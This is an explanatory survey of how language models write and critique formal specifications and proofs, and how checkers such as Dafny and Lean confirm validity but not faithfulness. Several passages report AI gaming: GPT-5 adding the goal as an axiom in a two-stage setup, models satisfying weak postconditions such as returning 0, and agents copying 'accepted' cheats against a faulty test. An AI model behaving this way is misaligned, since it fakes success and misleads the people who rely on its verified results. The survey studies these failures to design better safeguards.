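# Generator and critic language models in writing formal specifications

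## Specifications, generators, critics and checkers

A formal specification is a statement, in a language that a computer can process, of what a program, a proof or a plan must achieve. Formal verification means proving that a program meets its specification on every possible input, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. The idea goes back to the 1960s and the work of computer scientists such as Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra, but the labour has mostly confined it to kernels, compilers, cryptography and other code where a mistake is very expensive. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, attributes this labour to writing the specification and finding the proof. Writing the specification can be slow even for experts. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which translated a result of the mathematician Peter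 Scholze into the proof language Lean, specialists spent a month on the statement of one key theorem.

Language models now both propose and screen specifications, programs and proofs. In a common design, one model makes the proposal and a second model or a conventional program screens it. Understanding what the screening can establish requires a few ideas from program verification, and the task of returning the maximum of a non-empty list of integers is enough to introduce them.

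### Contracts and proof obligations

A program's specification usually has two parts. The precondition restricts the inputs, and whoever calls the program must make sure that it holds. The postcondition relates the output to the input. The program must make it true by the time it finishes, and may take the precondition for granted along the way. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the keywords are `requires` and `ensures`, and a specialist might write the maximum task like this:

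```
method Max(s: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  requires |s| > 0
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |s| ==> r >= s[i]
  ensures exists i :: 0 <= i < |s| && r == s[i]
{
  r := s[0];
  var k := 1;
  while k < |s|
    invariant 1 <= k <= |s|
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> r >= s[i]
    invariant exists i :: 0 <= i < k && r == s[i]
  {
    if r < s[k] { r := s[k]; }
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

`|s|` is the length of the list, and `s[i]` is the element at position i, counting from 0. The precondition excludes the empty list, which has no maximum. The first postcondition requires the result r to be at least as large as every element, and the second requires r to be one of the elements.

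The contract is also all that the rest of the program can rely on. Dafny's introductory guide illustrates this with an absolute-value method whose only postcondition is that the result is at least 0. If a caller passes in 3, Dafny cannot prove that the method returns 3, although it does, because Dafny uses only the method's contract, not its body, when checking the caller. Any other body that meets the contract could replace it, including one that always returns 0.

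A verifier derives proof obligations from the code and the contract. These are logical statements that must all hold for the program to meet its specification. Because the verifier cannot determine in advance how many times a loop will run, the programmer supplies a loop invariant, a property that holds on entry and after every pass. For a program that finds the maximum of a list, *Loop invariants* (2012) derives the invariant from the postcondition by replacing the end of the list with the current position. The invariant then states that the result r is the maximum of the part read so far.

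The obligations are then short enough to check by hand. On entry, k is 1 and r is `s[0]`, so r is the maximum of the first k elements. Each pass keeps the larger of r and the next element and adds 1 to k, so this remains true. The loop stops when k reaches the length of the list, and the invariant is then the same as the postcondition. Dafny also proves that `s[0]` exists (using the precondition), that every later access stays inside the list, and that the loop ends, because the distance from k to the end shrinks on each pass.

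### Program verifiers and proof assistants

Dafny and Verus, a similar tool for Rust, are program verifiers. They translate the obligations into queries for an SMT solver (usually Z3), a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. Each query is in effect a search for a counterexample, meaning inputs that satisfy the precondition but break an obligation. If Z3 returns "unsatisfiable", there are none. According to *Verus* (2023), the solver can prove many obligations without further help, while others need a lemma or a hint from the programmer. For example, one Fibonacci function avoids overflow only because the sequence never decreases, and proving that requires an induction that the solver does not find on its own.

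When a program verifier rejects a program, therefore, the program may be wrong, or the solver may have failed to find a proof that exists. An acceptance covers all executions, unless someone has instructed the tool to assume something without proof. The Verus guide advises against leaving such assumptions in a finished proof, and shows that after `assume(false)` Verus will accept that 2 + 2 = 5.

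In Lean, a proof assistant, the user or a model writes the proof out explicitly, mostly with tactics, which are commands that transform what remains to be proved until nothing is left. Lean's front end turns this text into a complete proof term, and a small core program, the kernel, checks the term. According to Lean's reference manual, the kernel does nothing else, so a bug in a tactic cannot make a false theorem pass. Preconditions and postconditions are written as ordinary definitions. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean, includes the task of removing the element at position k from an array. The precondition is that k is smaller than the array's length. The postcondition is that the new array is one element shorter, that everything before k is unchanged and that everything after k has moved one place toward the start. The prover's goal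 is the theorem that, for every input that satisfies the precondition, the program's output satisfies the postcondition.

The two kinds of tool require different amounts of trust. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, points out that Verus does not check proofs itself. Its verdict depends on the code that translates the problem into queries and on Z3. Both are large and change quickly, and Z3 has had dozens of bugs that affect the correctness of its answers. Philipp's project found more wrong "unsatisfiable" answers from Z3 and other solvers. The risk of a false proof is a reason to prefer a kernel, but a kernel protects no better than a solver against a valid proof of the wrong property.

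### Four specifications of "maximum"

The second `ensures` line in the Dafny program may look optional. Here are four candidate postconditions for the same request, all with the precondition that the list is not empty. Each is listed with a wrong program that satisfies it, if one exists.

| Candidate | Postcondition | Wrong program that meets it | Result for [3, 7, 5] |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | true | return 0 | 0 |
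| (b) | the result is at least every element | find the maximum and add 1 | 8 |
| (c) | the result is an element | return the first element | 3 |
| (d) | both (b) and (c) | none | 7 |

A verifier can prove all three wrong programs correct without making an error. Candidate (a) leaves nothing to prove about the result. For (b), if a number is at least as large as every element, so is that number plus one. For (c), the precondition guarantees that a first element exists, and the first element is an element.

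Candidate (d) excludes these programs because it allows only one value for each list. Suppose r and t both satisfy (d) for the same list. Since r is at least every element and t is an element, r ≥ t. By the same argument t ≥ r, so r = t. The maximum satisfies (d), so no other value does.

Candidates (b) and (c) are weak specifications because they accept some wrong results as well as the right ones. Candidate (a) is the extreme case, a vacuous specification, which accepts everything. Preconditions can also make a specification weak or vacuous. *SpecRL* (2026) notes that a precondition that is never true admits any behaviour, as does a postcondition that is always true. A less obvious case is a precondition that requires the list to have exactly one element. "Return the first element" then meets even (d), but the proof does not apply to longer lists.

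Such slips are easy to miss. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) examines a collection of Dafny specifications for basic programming problems, which the collection's creators had labelled by hand as wrong, weak or strong. One specification, for computing the maximum difference between any two elements of a list, was labelled "strong" even though it required only that no difference exceed the result, the same slip as in candidate (b).

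### Valid and faithful

A program or proof is valid, relative to a specification, if it meets that specification. A specification is faithful if it means what the original request meant. Checkers decide only validity, and a better solver or a smaller kernel would not change that, because the original request is not part of their input. Tan uses φ_given for the specification in the file and φ_intended for the one the user had in mind. In these terms, when Dafny verifies a program, it shows that the program satisfies φ_given, but not that it satisfies φ_intended. Lean's manual likewise distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means.

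Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, give a definition in terms of sets. A specification admits a certain set of input–output pairs, and the user intends a certain set. The specification is correct if the two sets are equal. A weak specification admits too much: (b) lets in the pair of [3, 7, 5] and 8. A specification can also be too strict and shut out results that the user wants. "The result is the first element and is at least every other element" would reject 7 for that list. (Researchers call the two virtues "soundness" and "completeness" but disagree about which is which. For Dai and colleagues a sound specification admits nothing wrong. For Lahiri it rejects nothing right.)

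No program can compare the two sets directly, because the user's intention is not formally written down anywhere. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, concludes that only the user can say whether a specification is correct, and gives an example of a request that is ambiguous even in English. A user asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the function could return [1, 2, 3, 4], keeping one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], removing every number that repeats. Each reading has a precise specification, and a program can be valid against either.

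People are also more likely to notice a specification that is too strict than one that is too weak. If it is too strict, correct programs fail to verify, and someone eventually asks why. If it is too weak, incorrect programs can verify too, and the people running the system see only a success. That success may come sooner than it would with a correct specification, because weak specifications are easier to meet.

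### The second role

Someone or something other than the checker must therefore compare the formal specification with the request. A person can do this, but people read specifications more slowly than models write them. The work is therefore split between a generator model, which writes the specification, and a critic model, which compares it with the request.

The generator is the language model that proposes a specification, a program or a proof. Translating ordinary language into a formal language is called autoformalization. Lahiri uses this term only for translating a complete text, and uses "intent formalization" when the request is incomplete and the aim may be only to settle its most doubtful points, possibly with a few tests. A checker is a symbolic program that accepts or rejects a proposal by fixed rules. Parsers, type checkers, program verifiers such as Dafny, and Lean's kernel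 are all checkers. A critic is a language model that judges what a generator has proposed. It can read the English request next to the formula, so it may notice that (b) allows 8 as the maximum of [3, 7, 5].

A critic's approval guarantees less than a checker's. When a checker accepts a program, a definite mathematical claim follows, provided the checker has no bugs. A critic's acceptance of a specification is only as reliable as the critic's record, especially its false-accept rate (the share of wrong candidates it accepts). Concrete examples can support the critic's judgement, because a faithful specification must accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones. A few well-chosen examples are enough to distinguish (a) to (d).

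A generator that checks its own work may miss its errors, because a model's mistakes tend to repeat. Dai and colleagues had Qwen3.6-Flash formalize one task 30 times. The task asks for the largest position at which a list steps down, or −1 if it never does. Five of the specifications were correct, while eight made the same error of accepting −1 even for lists that do step down. A majority vote among the 30 would have chosen the error. A critic is useful to the extent that its mistakes differ from the generator's.

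If a generator that must produce a verified program can also edit the specification, it can make the job trivial by replacing (d) with (a). One remedy is to freeze the specification, so that the generator must return it unchanged. In Philipp's system, the agents that write the code cannot alter the specification once a person and separate reviewing agents have approved it. Philipp states explicitly that freezing protects a specification's integrity but does not make it correct. If the reviewers approve (b), the system will preserve (b).

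A weak specification does more harm when the checker's verdict serves as a training signal. In reinforcement learning from an automatic reward, a model makes several attempts at the same task, a program scores each one, and the training step makes the better-scoring attempts more probable and the others less probable. Tan's Dafny experiments used eight attempts per task. If an attempt scores 1 when it verifies and 0 when it does not, and two of the eight verify, the average is 0.25. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives about +1.7 for the two successes and −0.6 for the six failures, and these numbers set the direction and size of the update. The reason an attempt verified does not affect the calculation. Under (b), "find the maximum and add 1" gets the same score as the correct program. Under (a), so does "return 0", which the model is likely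 to find sooner because it needs no loop or invariant. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) defines reward hacking as exploiting weaknesses in the reward specification instead of solving the intended task. This can happen even when the checker works correctly. In one of Tan's tasks, the postcondition required only that the result be at least 0, and the model returned 0.

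## Dividing the work between models

One model can write a formal statement, prove it and compare it with the request in a single answer. The work can also be split among a formalizer that writes the statement, a prover that tries to prove it and a critic that judges it. These are often the same model called several times with different instructions, in which case the roles are separated only by what input each call receives and what it can change.

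A prover that can edit its specification can weaken it, as in the maximum task, and a critic that reads the prover's explanation of why the change was harmless may accept it. Limiting what the prover can edit and what the critic can read reduces these risks, but it also prevents the prover from repairing a wrong specification and may leave the critic with too little information to judge.

### One pass or two stages

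*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) compared a single pass with a division into two stages on 303 logic problems, 203 from the FOLIO collection and 100 from Multi-LogiEval. Each problem gives premises in English and asks whether a conclusion is true, false or uncertain. The model has to invent Lean names for the people, things and properties in the problem, write the premises as axioms (statements that Lean accepts without proof), write the conclusion as a theorem, and prove either the theorem or its negation. If it can prove neither, it should answer "Uncertain". No library constrains the translation, so a model could reach any answer by choosing convenient axioms.

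The models were GPT-5 (August 2025 version) and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025). Both are well over a year old, and current models may have different rates. Each model tried every problem three times in each condition. When its code did not compile, it received the error messages and could try again, up to three attempts in all.

Kim and colleagues ran the single pass with three different prompts:

- **Baseline.** The model chose its own answer, after seeing worked examples of all three kinds.
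- **Directed.** The prompt told the model which answer to prove, once "true" and once "false" for each problem. The model could report failure.
- **Nudged.** The prompt added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough, and left out the example of an honest failure.

Directing the model to prove both a conclusion and its negation tests whether its translations are faithful. Faithful translations of consistent premises cannot support both, so if both proofs succeed, either the premises contradict each other or at least one translation is wrong.

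In the two-stage version, the model wrote the axioms and the theorem in a first call, with Lean's placeholder `sorry` in place of the proof. In a second call, the same model received this file and the English text and had to supply the proof.

Kim and colleagues detected little cheating in the single pass. In the baseline, the models answered "Uncertain" in 27–43% of cases, and 94–98% of their definite answers were right. When the prompt demanded a particular answer, they reported failure in 40–76% of cases. On FOLIO, both directions succeeded for 7 to 11 problems, depending on the model and prompt, but most of these had contradictory premises, from which anything follows. Without the faulty problems, 0 to 4 remained. The nudge may have had some effect, since a judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, found an unfaithful translation behind 17 of 49 wrong answers under the nudged prompt, compared with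 12 of 75 under the other two.

The judge rated the translation as faithful in the remaining 95 of these 124 wrong answers, although a valid proof from faithful axioms should not lead to a wrong answer. Some of these problems presumably have wrong labels or ambiguous wording, and in others the judge may have missed an error.

Splitting the work made the results worse for both models. In the table, precision is the share of "true" and "false" answers that were right, and accuracy also counts "Uncertain" answers.

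| | GPT-5, FOLIO | GPT-5, Multi-LogiEval | DeepSeek-R1, FOLIO | DeepSeek-R1, Multi-LogiEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, one pass (baseline) | 93.8% | 98.2% | 93.9% | 96.7% |
| Precision, two stages | 70.5% | 90.9% | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Accuracy, one pass (baseline) | 85.3% | 72.2% | 86.6% | 70.5% |
| Accuracy, two stages | 69.9% | 59.1% | 76.4% | 65.7% |

On FOLIO, most of the additional errors came from problems whose correct answer is "Uncertain". There were 69 such problems, and each model made 207 attempts at them in each condition. GPT-5 wrongly proved a definite answer 13 times in the one-pass condition and 90 times in the two-stage condition. For DeepSeek-R1 the numbers were 12 and 55.

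In 107 of 909 runs, GPT-5's second stage added axioms that the first stage had not written. The judge classified 105 of these additions. In 59 of them, the new axiom was the conclusion itself, which makes the proof a single step. Another 17 added common-sense facts, 13 added claims with no basis in the text, and 12 created a contradiction. On problems where GPT-5 added axioms in some runs but not in others, the runs with added axioms took 2.06 attempts on average, compared with 1.31 for the rest. GPT-5 therefore seems to have added axioms mostly after failing to prove the conclusion without them.

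To keep the formalization "locked" between the stages, as they describe it, Kim and colleagues only instructed the model in the prompt not to modify the axioms or the theorem. Nothing prevented the second call from returning a different file. They found the additions afterwards by comparing the two files.

DeepSeek-R1 altered the axioms only twice. Its errors were mostly already in the first file, where the comparison could not find them. One FOLIO problem shows both failures. A premise says that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion says that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. To get from one to the other, a proof needs a rule connecting a place with the event held there. In simplified notation, the models wrote:

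| | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Premise, first stage | MostMedalsAtPlace(US, Tokyo) | MostMedalsAtGames(US, LastOlympics) |
| Goal, first stage | MostMedalsAtGames(US, LastOlympics) | MostMedalsAtGames(US, LastOlympics) |
| Axiom added in second stage | the goal | none |
| Final answer | Uncertain | True |

GPT-5 translated the premise correctly but could not derive the goal, so it added the goal as an axiom. The axiom is in the second file but not in the first, so a simple comparison of the two exposes it. GPT-5 also answered "Uncertain" although its proof had compiled, apparently because it treated the new axiom as illegitimate. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were the goal. Its two files agree, so only a comparison with the English could reveal the mistake, and the judge model missed it when making that comparison.

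Kim and colleagues tested a split with no enforcement, in which the second stage could not send a poor formalization back to the first. This split lowered precision for these two models, but the result does not show that dividing the work is a bad idea in general. They acknowledge that this restriction may itself have caused some of the unfaithful proofs. The single pass also leaves no earlier file to compare with, so an axiom added there is harder to notice.

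### Limiting what each agent can change

MerLean-Prover (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026) has both of the missing features. Its input is a Lean file containing a theorem that is stated but not proved, so the system never has to translate the main theorem from English. It does have to invent intermediate statements, which can be wrong.

It has three types of agent, each with fixed rights. The Planning Agent can edit only the plan, an ordered list of intermediate statements that lead to the target. The Lean Agent can edit only Lean code. The Check Agent can edit nothing, and each call to it answers one true-or-false question. By default all three use the same model, Claude Opus 4.7. They work in a loop:

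1. The Planning Agent writes the plan. The plan also stores the target theorem exactly as the input file states it.
2. The Lean Agent takes the next open statement and writes code until the file builds or its attempts run out. It may leave gaps marked `sorry`.
3. If the file builds without gaps, a Check Agent decides whether it still proves the statement in the plan. If so, the loop moves on.
4. If gaps remain, one Check Agent decides whether the statement is true as written, and another whether to split it into smaller ones.
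5. When a statement is false, has drifted or needs splitting, the Planning Agent revises the plan, and the system reopens everything that depended on the old version.
6. At the end, an audit confirms that the target is unchanged and that the proof contains no `sorry` and no added axiom.

The trick GPT-5 used most often in the two-stage experiment would fail the last step, whatever the prompt had said. In the fifth step, a prover that gets stuck on a bad statement can send it back to be changed, but may not change it itself.

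Li and colleagues describe one run in detail, on Burnside's theorem about permutation groups of prime degree. The first plan had six statements. The Lean code for one of them built without errors, but the Check Agent rejected it as a weakened version of the statement, and the Planning Agent rewrote the statement. Later a Check Agent found that another statement was false because it lacked a hypothesis. The plan grew to 32 statements before the proof was complete.

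The check for weakened statements mainly saves effort here. Lean's kernel checks the whole proof of the target, and the target cannot change, so a weakened intermediate statement could not have led to a false result. Without the check, the system would have spent hours building on such a statement before it turned out to be useless.

MerLean-Prover proved 10 of the 23 theorems in FormalQualBench, a benchmark at the level of doctoral qualifying exams, though one proof took 40 minutes longer than the four-hour limit. The best earlier open-source system, OpenGauss, proved eight. Li and colleagues conclude that a system's design matters as well as the strength of its model, but they did not test a version with the roles merged or the checks removed. MerLean-Prover also cost 1.4 to 4.6 times as much as OpenGauss on the four theorems for which both systems' costs are known.

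Some evidence suggests that elaborate roles are not the main source of success. In *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) built a prover from a single proposing agent, the Lean compiler, a memory and a reviewer, and tested the effect of adding the parts one at a time on 100 competition problems. Returning the compiler's errors to the proposer helped most, followed by memory and then by tools for searching Lean's library. On the full PutnamBench benchmark, the agent proved 54.7% of the theorems with about 4.2 million tokens per problem, while Hilbert, a much more complex system, proved 55.9% with about 1,880 million.

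Requena and colleagues did not test the agent without its reviewer, whose job is to catch altered statements and tricks that get past the compiler. The number of theorems proved would be a poor measure of a critic's value, because a critic rejects results and removing it could raise the apparent success rate. A useful ablation would count the wrong results accepted with and without the critic. No such ablation is reported for any of the provers described here.

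### Judging the statement and judging the proof

If the input is a research paper instead of a Lean file, the system must write the main statement too. *Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) presents Theo, a system built for this. A coordinating model, the orchestrator, assigns work to other agents and can return to an earlier step when something fails. One agent extracts the main theorem and everything needed to understand it. Others define the concepts missing from Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, and then state the theorem in Lean before it is proved.

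Theo has two critics. The Faithfulness Judge compares Lean code with the English statement it is supposed to express. The Proof Critic examines a proof in ordinary mathematical language and receives no Lean code.

Before the Faithfulness Judge sees any code, a tool removes the comments. The model that wrote the code also wrote the comments, which might describe the code's intended meaning instead of its actual one. For instance, the comment "r is the maximum" could mislead the judge if the postcondition below it only requires r to be at least every element. The judge then makes two kinds of comparison. In the direct comparison, a model reads the Lean code next to the English statement. In the blind comparison, one agent translates the Lean code back into English, and the judge compares the result with the original statement. Theo runs each comparison with two different models, for four checks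 in total. A final agent examines every reported discrepancy, and one confirmed error is enough to reject the code.

The Proof Critic returns questions instead of a verdict. It looks for steps that need an unstated assumption, terms that the proof uses before defining them, and arguments that prove something weaker than the goal. The agent that wrote the proof answers the questions and revises the text until the critic returns no more questions or the process reaches its round limit. Other agents break the proof into lemmas and translate them into Lean only after this review ends.

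The two critics' mistakes have different consequences. If the Proof Critic accepts a bad argument, the Lean proof will fail later, and the system will have lost time and money. If the Faithfulness Judge accepts a bad statement, Lean may well accept a proof of it, and no later program will catch the error. This is a good reason to run four checks on the statement. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes a system with the same asymmetry. One agent writes an informal proof, another reviews it until it passes, and a third translates the result into Lean and fills the gaps. Lean can catch a faulty step that the reviewer missed, but not a mistranslated theorem.

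Theo also enforces its lock with a program called Claim Check, which accepts a proof only if its statement matches the assigned one byte for byte. The prover can still add helper lemmas. If the prover fails, it reports whether a hypothesis is missing, a lemma is too weak, or it is stuck, and the orchestrator can then have the statement in question rewritten. The orchestrator also makes the prover attempt a theorem before the lemmas it depends on, assuming for the attempt that they are true. This reveals a useless lemma before the prover spends effort proving it.

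Theo does allow new axioms for results that a paper cites from earlier work, after the Faithfulness Judge has compared each one with its source. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues applied the system to the main theorems of seven papers. Two of the formal proofs needed no such axioms, and the other five use one to three each. In one of the five, the axiom is a step of the paper's own argument. Theo found a counterexample to a lemma in the published proof, could not repair the argument and left the step as an assumption, though the theorem may still be true. Relying on any of these five results requires reading its axioms as well as the final statement.

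Theo proved all 32 problems in a random sample from PutnamBench. Those problems are already stated in Lean, so the result measures proving, not translation. Human experts checked the statements for the seven papers. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues do not report results with one critic doing both jobs, with the comments left in, or without the blind checks. How often models judge faithfulness correctly must be measured separately.

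### Hiding the reasoning from the critic

OpenProver, a system for proving theorems in Lean (Kripner and Straka, 2026), puts more weight on what each agent can see. A Planner keeps a short working document and a store of longer notes and results. It sends tasks to several Workers at once, such as proving a lemma or looking for a counterexample. Each Worker sees only the text of its task, not the reasoning of the Planner or other Workers, so one bad idea is less likely to affect every attempt.

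When a Worker finishes, a Verifier reads its output and writes a criticism for the Planner. The Verifier does not see the Worker's reasoning, because Kripner and Straka want to keep the Verifier from following the same flawed line of thought. The Planner then decides what to try next, and can save a piece of Lean code in the store only if Lean accepts it. Once the system has an informal proof, it tries to turn that proof into a Lean proof of the given statement, and may go back to the informal version if it finds a flaw.

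MerLean-Prover's Check Agent is in the same position as OpenProver's Verifier. *QED* (2026), another multi-agent prover, separates its agents for a similar reason. The paper reports circular reasoning when a prover and a verifier shared a context. In one set of 214 candidate proofs, the separate verifier accepted only 17, which shows that it was strict but not how many of its decisions were right.

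On 185 theorems from the ProofNet benchmark, OpenProver proved 57.3% with the model Kimi K2.5 and 28.1% with Leanstral. The same models proved 36.8% and 21.1% when they worked in one long conversation, with the same token budget and unlimited use of Lean. This comparison tests the system only as a whole, so the gain could come from the Planner, the parallel Workers or the notes. No version let the Verifier read the reasoning, so the effect of hiding it wasn't tested.

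*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) is a more direct test, though from outside formal verification. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and had a model review them under four conditions. The score, F1, combines the share of planted errors the reviewer found with the share of its reports that were correct.

| Reviewer | F1 |
|---|---|
| New session, without the earlier conversation | 28.6% |
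| Same session, one review | 27.1% |
| Separate agent that knows the context | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.7% |

Only the difference between the first and last rows is statistically significant, so a new session was clearly better than a second review in the old session, but not clearly better than a single review in the old session. Repeated review may do harm. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an experiment in which a second round of review by the same model raised the number of false alarms by 62%.

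*When Does a Second Model Help?* also notes that Song's new session changed two things at once, because the reviewer could see neither the original request nor the conversation. A critic of specifications needs the request to judge whether a specification is faithful, but it does not need the generator's arguments.

The generator's arguments can still be useful evidence. In the Olympic example, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included the statement that its reading of the premise "would make the theorem trivial". In another of Kim and colleagues' problems, DeepSeek-R1 turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores, and this interpretation also appeared in its reasoning. The judge did not detect the change. A critic that had read the reasoning might have caught both errors, or might have accepted the model's justification for them. Hiding the reasoning plausibly helps, but the measured benefit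 so far is small.

### When agents share a history

Agents that work together usually share a record, such as a plan, a file of earlier attempts or a long conversation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, investigated what happens when such a record contains a cheat. Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Vaid also instructed them not to write code to suit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna.

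When these agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a file of its teammates' earlier submissions, where those that had passed the visible tests were labeled "accepted". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Models differed a great deal, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

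Cheating can spread even when a critic rejects it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Other agents then saw the cheats in the record, nearly all labeled "rejected", and 59 of the 172 cheated anyway. Vaid suggests that cheating spreads because an "accepted" label works as permission and because the record shows a method known to pass the test. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, which supports the first explanation, and the remaining copying fits the second.

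The timing of warnings made a large difference. Among agents that saw both a cheat and an honest agent's warning about it, 20% still cheated if the cheat had no label when the warning was posted, compared with 82% if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted.

Vaid's tasks did not involve formal proofs, where the rates may differ. But the situation is similar when a program verifies against a weak specification, or a proof compiles with an added axiom. If the system records the result as "verified" before a critic has examined the specification, later agents have an example and a reason to think it acceptable. Having the critic look first is safer, as in MerLean-Prover, where a statement counts as finished only after the faithfulness check. Removing rejected attempts from the record might also help, but Vaid did not test this.

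The form in which an agent receives its history also matters. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. When agents continued the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. If a prover gets stuck and starts adding axioms, it may therefore be better to start a new session with short notes than to let the prover continue with its full history.

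## Checking syntax, types and the shape of an answer

A few symbolic checks can remove malformed specifications before a critic or a person reviews them. The checks run in a fixed order because each needs the result of the one before. A parser first turns the text into a tree of expressions. Other programs then check that every name in the tree exists and that every relation has the right number and types of arguments. A consistency check then looks for conditions that cannot all be true at once. If the specification has to contain an answer, such as a number or a set, the answer's form must also be checked, which is much harder.

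### Goals for a planner

Goals for automated planners are short enough to illustrate all of these checks except the one on the form of an answer. A classical planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a given starting state to one that satisfies a goal. Most planners read the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A domain file declares the types of objects, the predicates (properties and relations that can hold) and the available actions. A problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. In many applications the domain already exists and sensors or a game engine supply the starting state, so a language model only needs to write the goal.

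Suppose a household robot's domain declares a predicate `on`, which takes an item and a surface. The objects are `apple0` and `pear0`, which are items, and `table0` and `counter0`, which are surfaces. The user asks the robot to put the apple on the table. The right goal is `(on apple0 table0)`, and these are six wrong ones:

| Goal | Fault | Stopped by |
|---|---|---|
| `(on apple0 table0` | a parenthesis is missing | parser |
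| `(atop apple0 table0)` | the domain has no predicate `atop` | name check |
| `(on apple0)` | the surface is missing | arity check (number of arguments) |
| `(on apple0 pear0)` | the pear is an item, not a surface | type check |
| `(and (on apple0 table0) (on apple0 counter0))` | the apple is in two places | consistency check |
| `(on pear0 table0)` | it names the wrong fruit | nothing |

The last goal names a real object of the right type and describes a state the robot can reach, so the planner will find a plan and the robot will put the pear on the table. Stricter types would not help, since `on` has to accept any item a user might want moved. Finding the mistake requires comparing the goal with the request.

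The consistency check needs facts that PDDL's types do not express, such as that an item cannot be in two places. *AutoGPT+P* (Birr, Pohl and colleagues, 2024) expressed such facts as rules in the logic programming language Prolog, for a robot planner that got its goals from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The program first rewrites a goal as alternatives joined by "or", each a group of conditions joined by "and". It accepts the goal if any alternative breaks no rules. Otherwise, it takes the alternative that breaks the fewest rules and sends the model a prewritten error message about it.

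In one case the request was "Pick up the apple and move it to the trash". The model wrote a goal in which the apple was both in the robot's hand and in the trash can. The error message was that an object in an agent's hand cannot be anywhere else, and the model removed the condition about the hand. This was the right repair, because picking up the apple is a step towards the end state, not part of it. Without the check, the planner would have received an impossible goal and might have reported that no plan exists, or searched until its time limit (300 seconds in these experiments). Neither result would have shown what was wrong with the goal.

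Correcting syntax and consistency errors in this way raised GPT-4's success rate from 78% to 98% on an existing set of robot instructions called SayCan. Most of the gain came from one group of instructions written in a structured style, where the rate rose from 20% to 93%. On Birr and colleagues' own, more varied set, the overall success rate rose only from 79% to 81%. That set included hints such as "I am thirsty", for which the rate rose from 43% to 47%. The checks helped much more with contradictions in the model's output than with misinterpretations of the user's request. They also accept goals that are too strict. If the user says "Bring me an apple or a banana", a goal that requires the apple passes because it is consistent and correctly typed.

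### When a goal cannot be expressed

Newer models rarely write malformed goals. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models on 90 requests from eight domains, four of them based on video games. Employees of the researchers' company wrote the requests, and more than half came from people who had no experience with PDDL and could not see the domain files. Half the requests had no PDDL translation in their domain.

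The prompt contained the domain, a list of the objects and the request. The models could reply with either a goal and no commentary, or a message that began "Goal cannot be expressed" and gave a short reason, such as a missing predicate, a missing object or an ambiguous request. All six models date from 2025.

| Model | Correct | Wrote a goal for an inexpressible request | Refused an expressible request | Invalid syntax |
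|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93% | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| o3 | 93% | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The percentages imply 33 wrong replies out of 540. A parser would have caught one of them. Another 18 were goals written for inexpressible requests, and nine were unnecessary refusals. The other five were presumably well-formed goals with the wrong meaning. A name check might have caught some of the 18 if they used predicates missing from the domain, but Balyo and colleagues do not report how many did.

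One of the inexpressible requests was "Eliminate a bot with a shotgun". The domain covers weapons, ammunition and health, so a goal can presumably require that the bot be dead, but not that a shotgun killed it. A model that has to return some goal is likely to leave out the shotgun. The resulting weak specification passes every check in the first table, but the planner may satisfy it with a plan that uses a pistol.

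The option to refuse therefore matters. With an earlier version of the prompt, the models often wrote goals for inexpressible requests, and Balyo and colleagues reduced the problem by listing reasons why a translation might be impossible. They also found that accuracy fell when the prompt included a long problem file, so they replaced the file with the list of objects. They counted every refusal of an inexpressible request as correct without checking the explanation, so some of those refusals may have been made for the wrong reasons.

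### A parser or a model as syntax checker

A language model can also check syntax in place of a parser. *VernaCopter* (van de Laar, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a drone planner in which GPT-4o translates the user's command into signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold at particular times. For example, the drone must be at the key at some point in the first 30 seconds. A second language model then checks the syntax and returns the formula either unchanged or corrected. Its prompt forbids it to change the meaning. An optimizer computes the flight path from that formula.

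The drone reached its goal without a collision in all 50 trials of each of two simulated scenes. A model that wrote the flight path directly, without a formula, reached the goal in 51% of trials in one scene and 4% in the other. This is good evidence for using a formula and an optimizer, but it doesn't show whether the syntax checker contributed anything, because no trial used the formula and optimizer without it.

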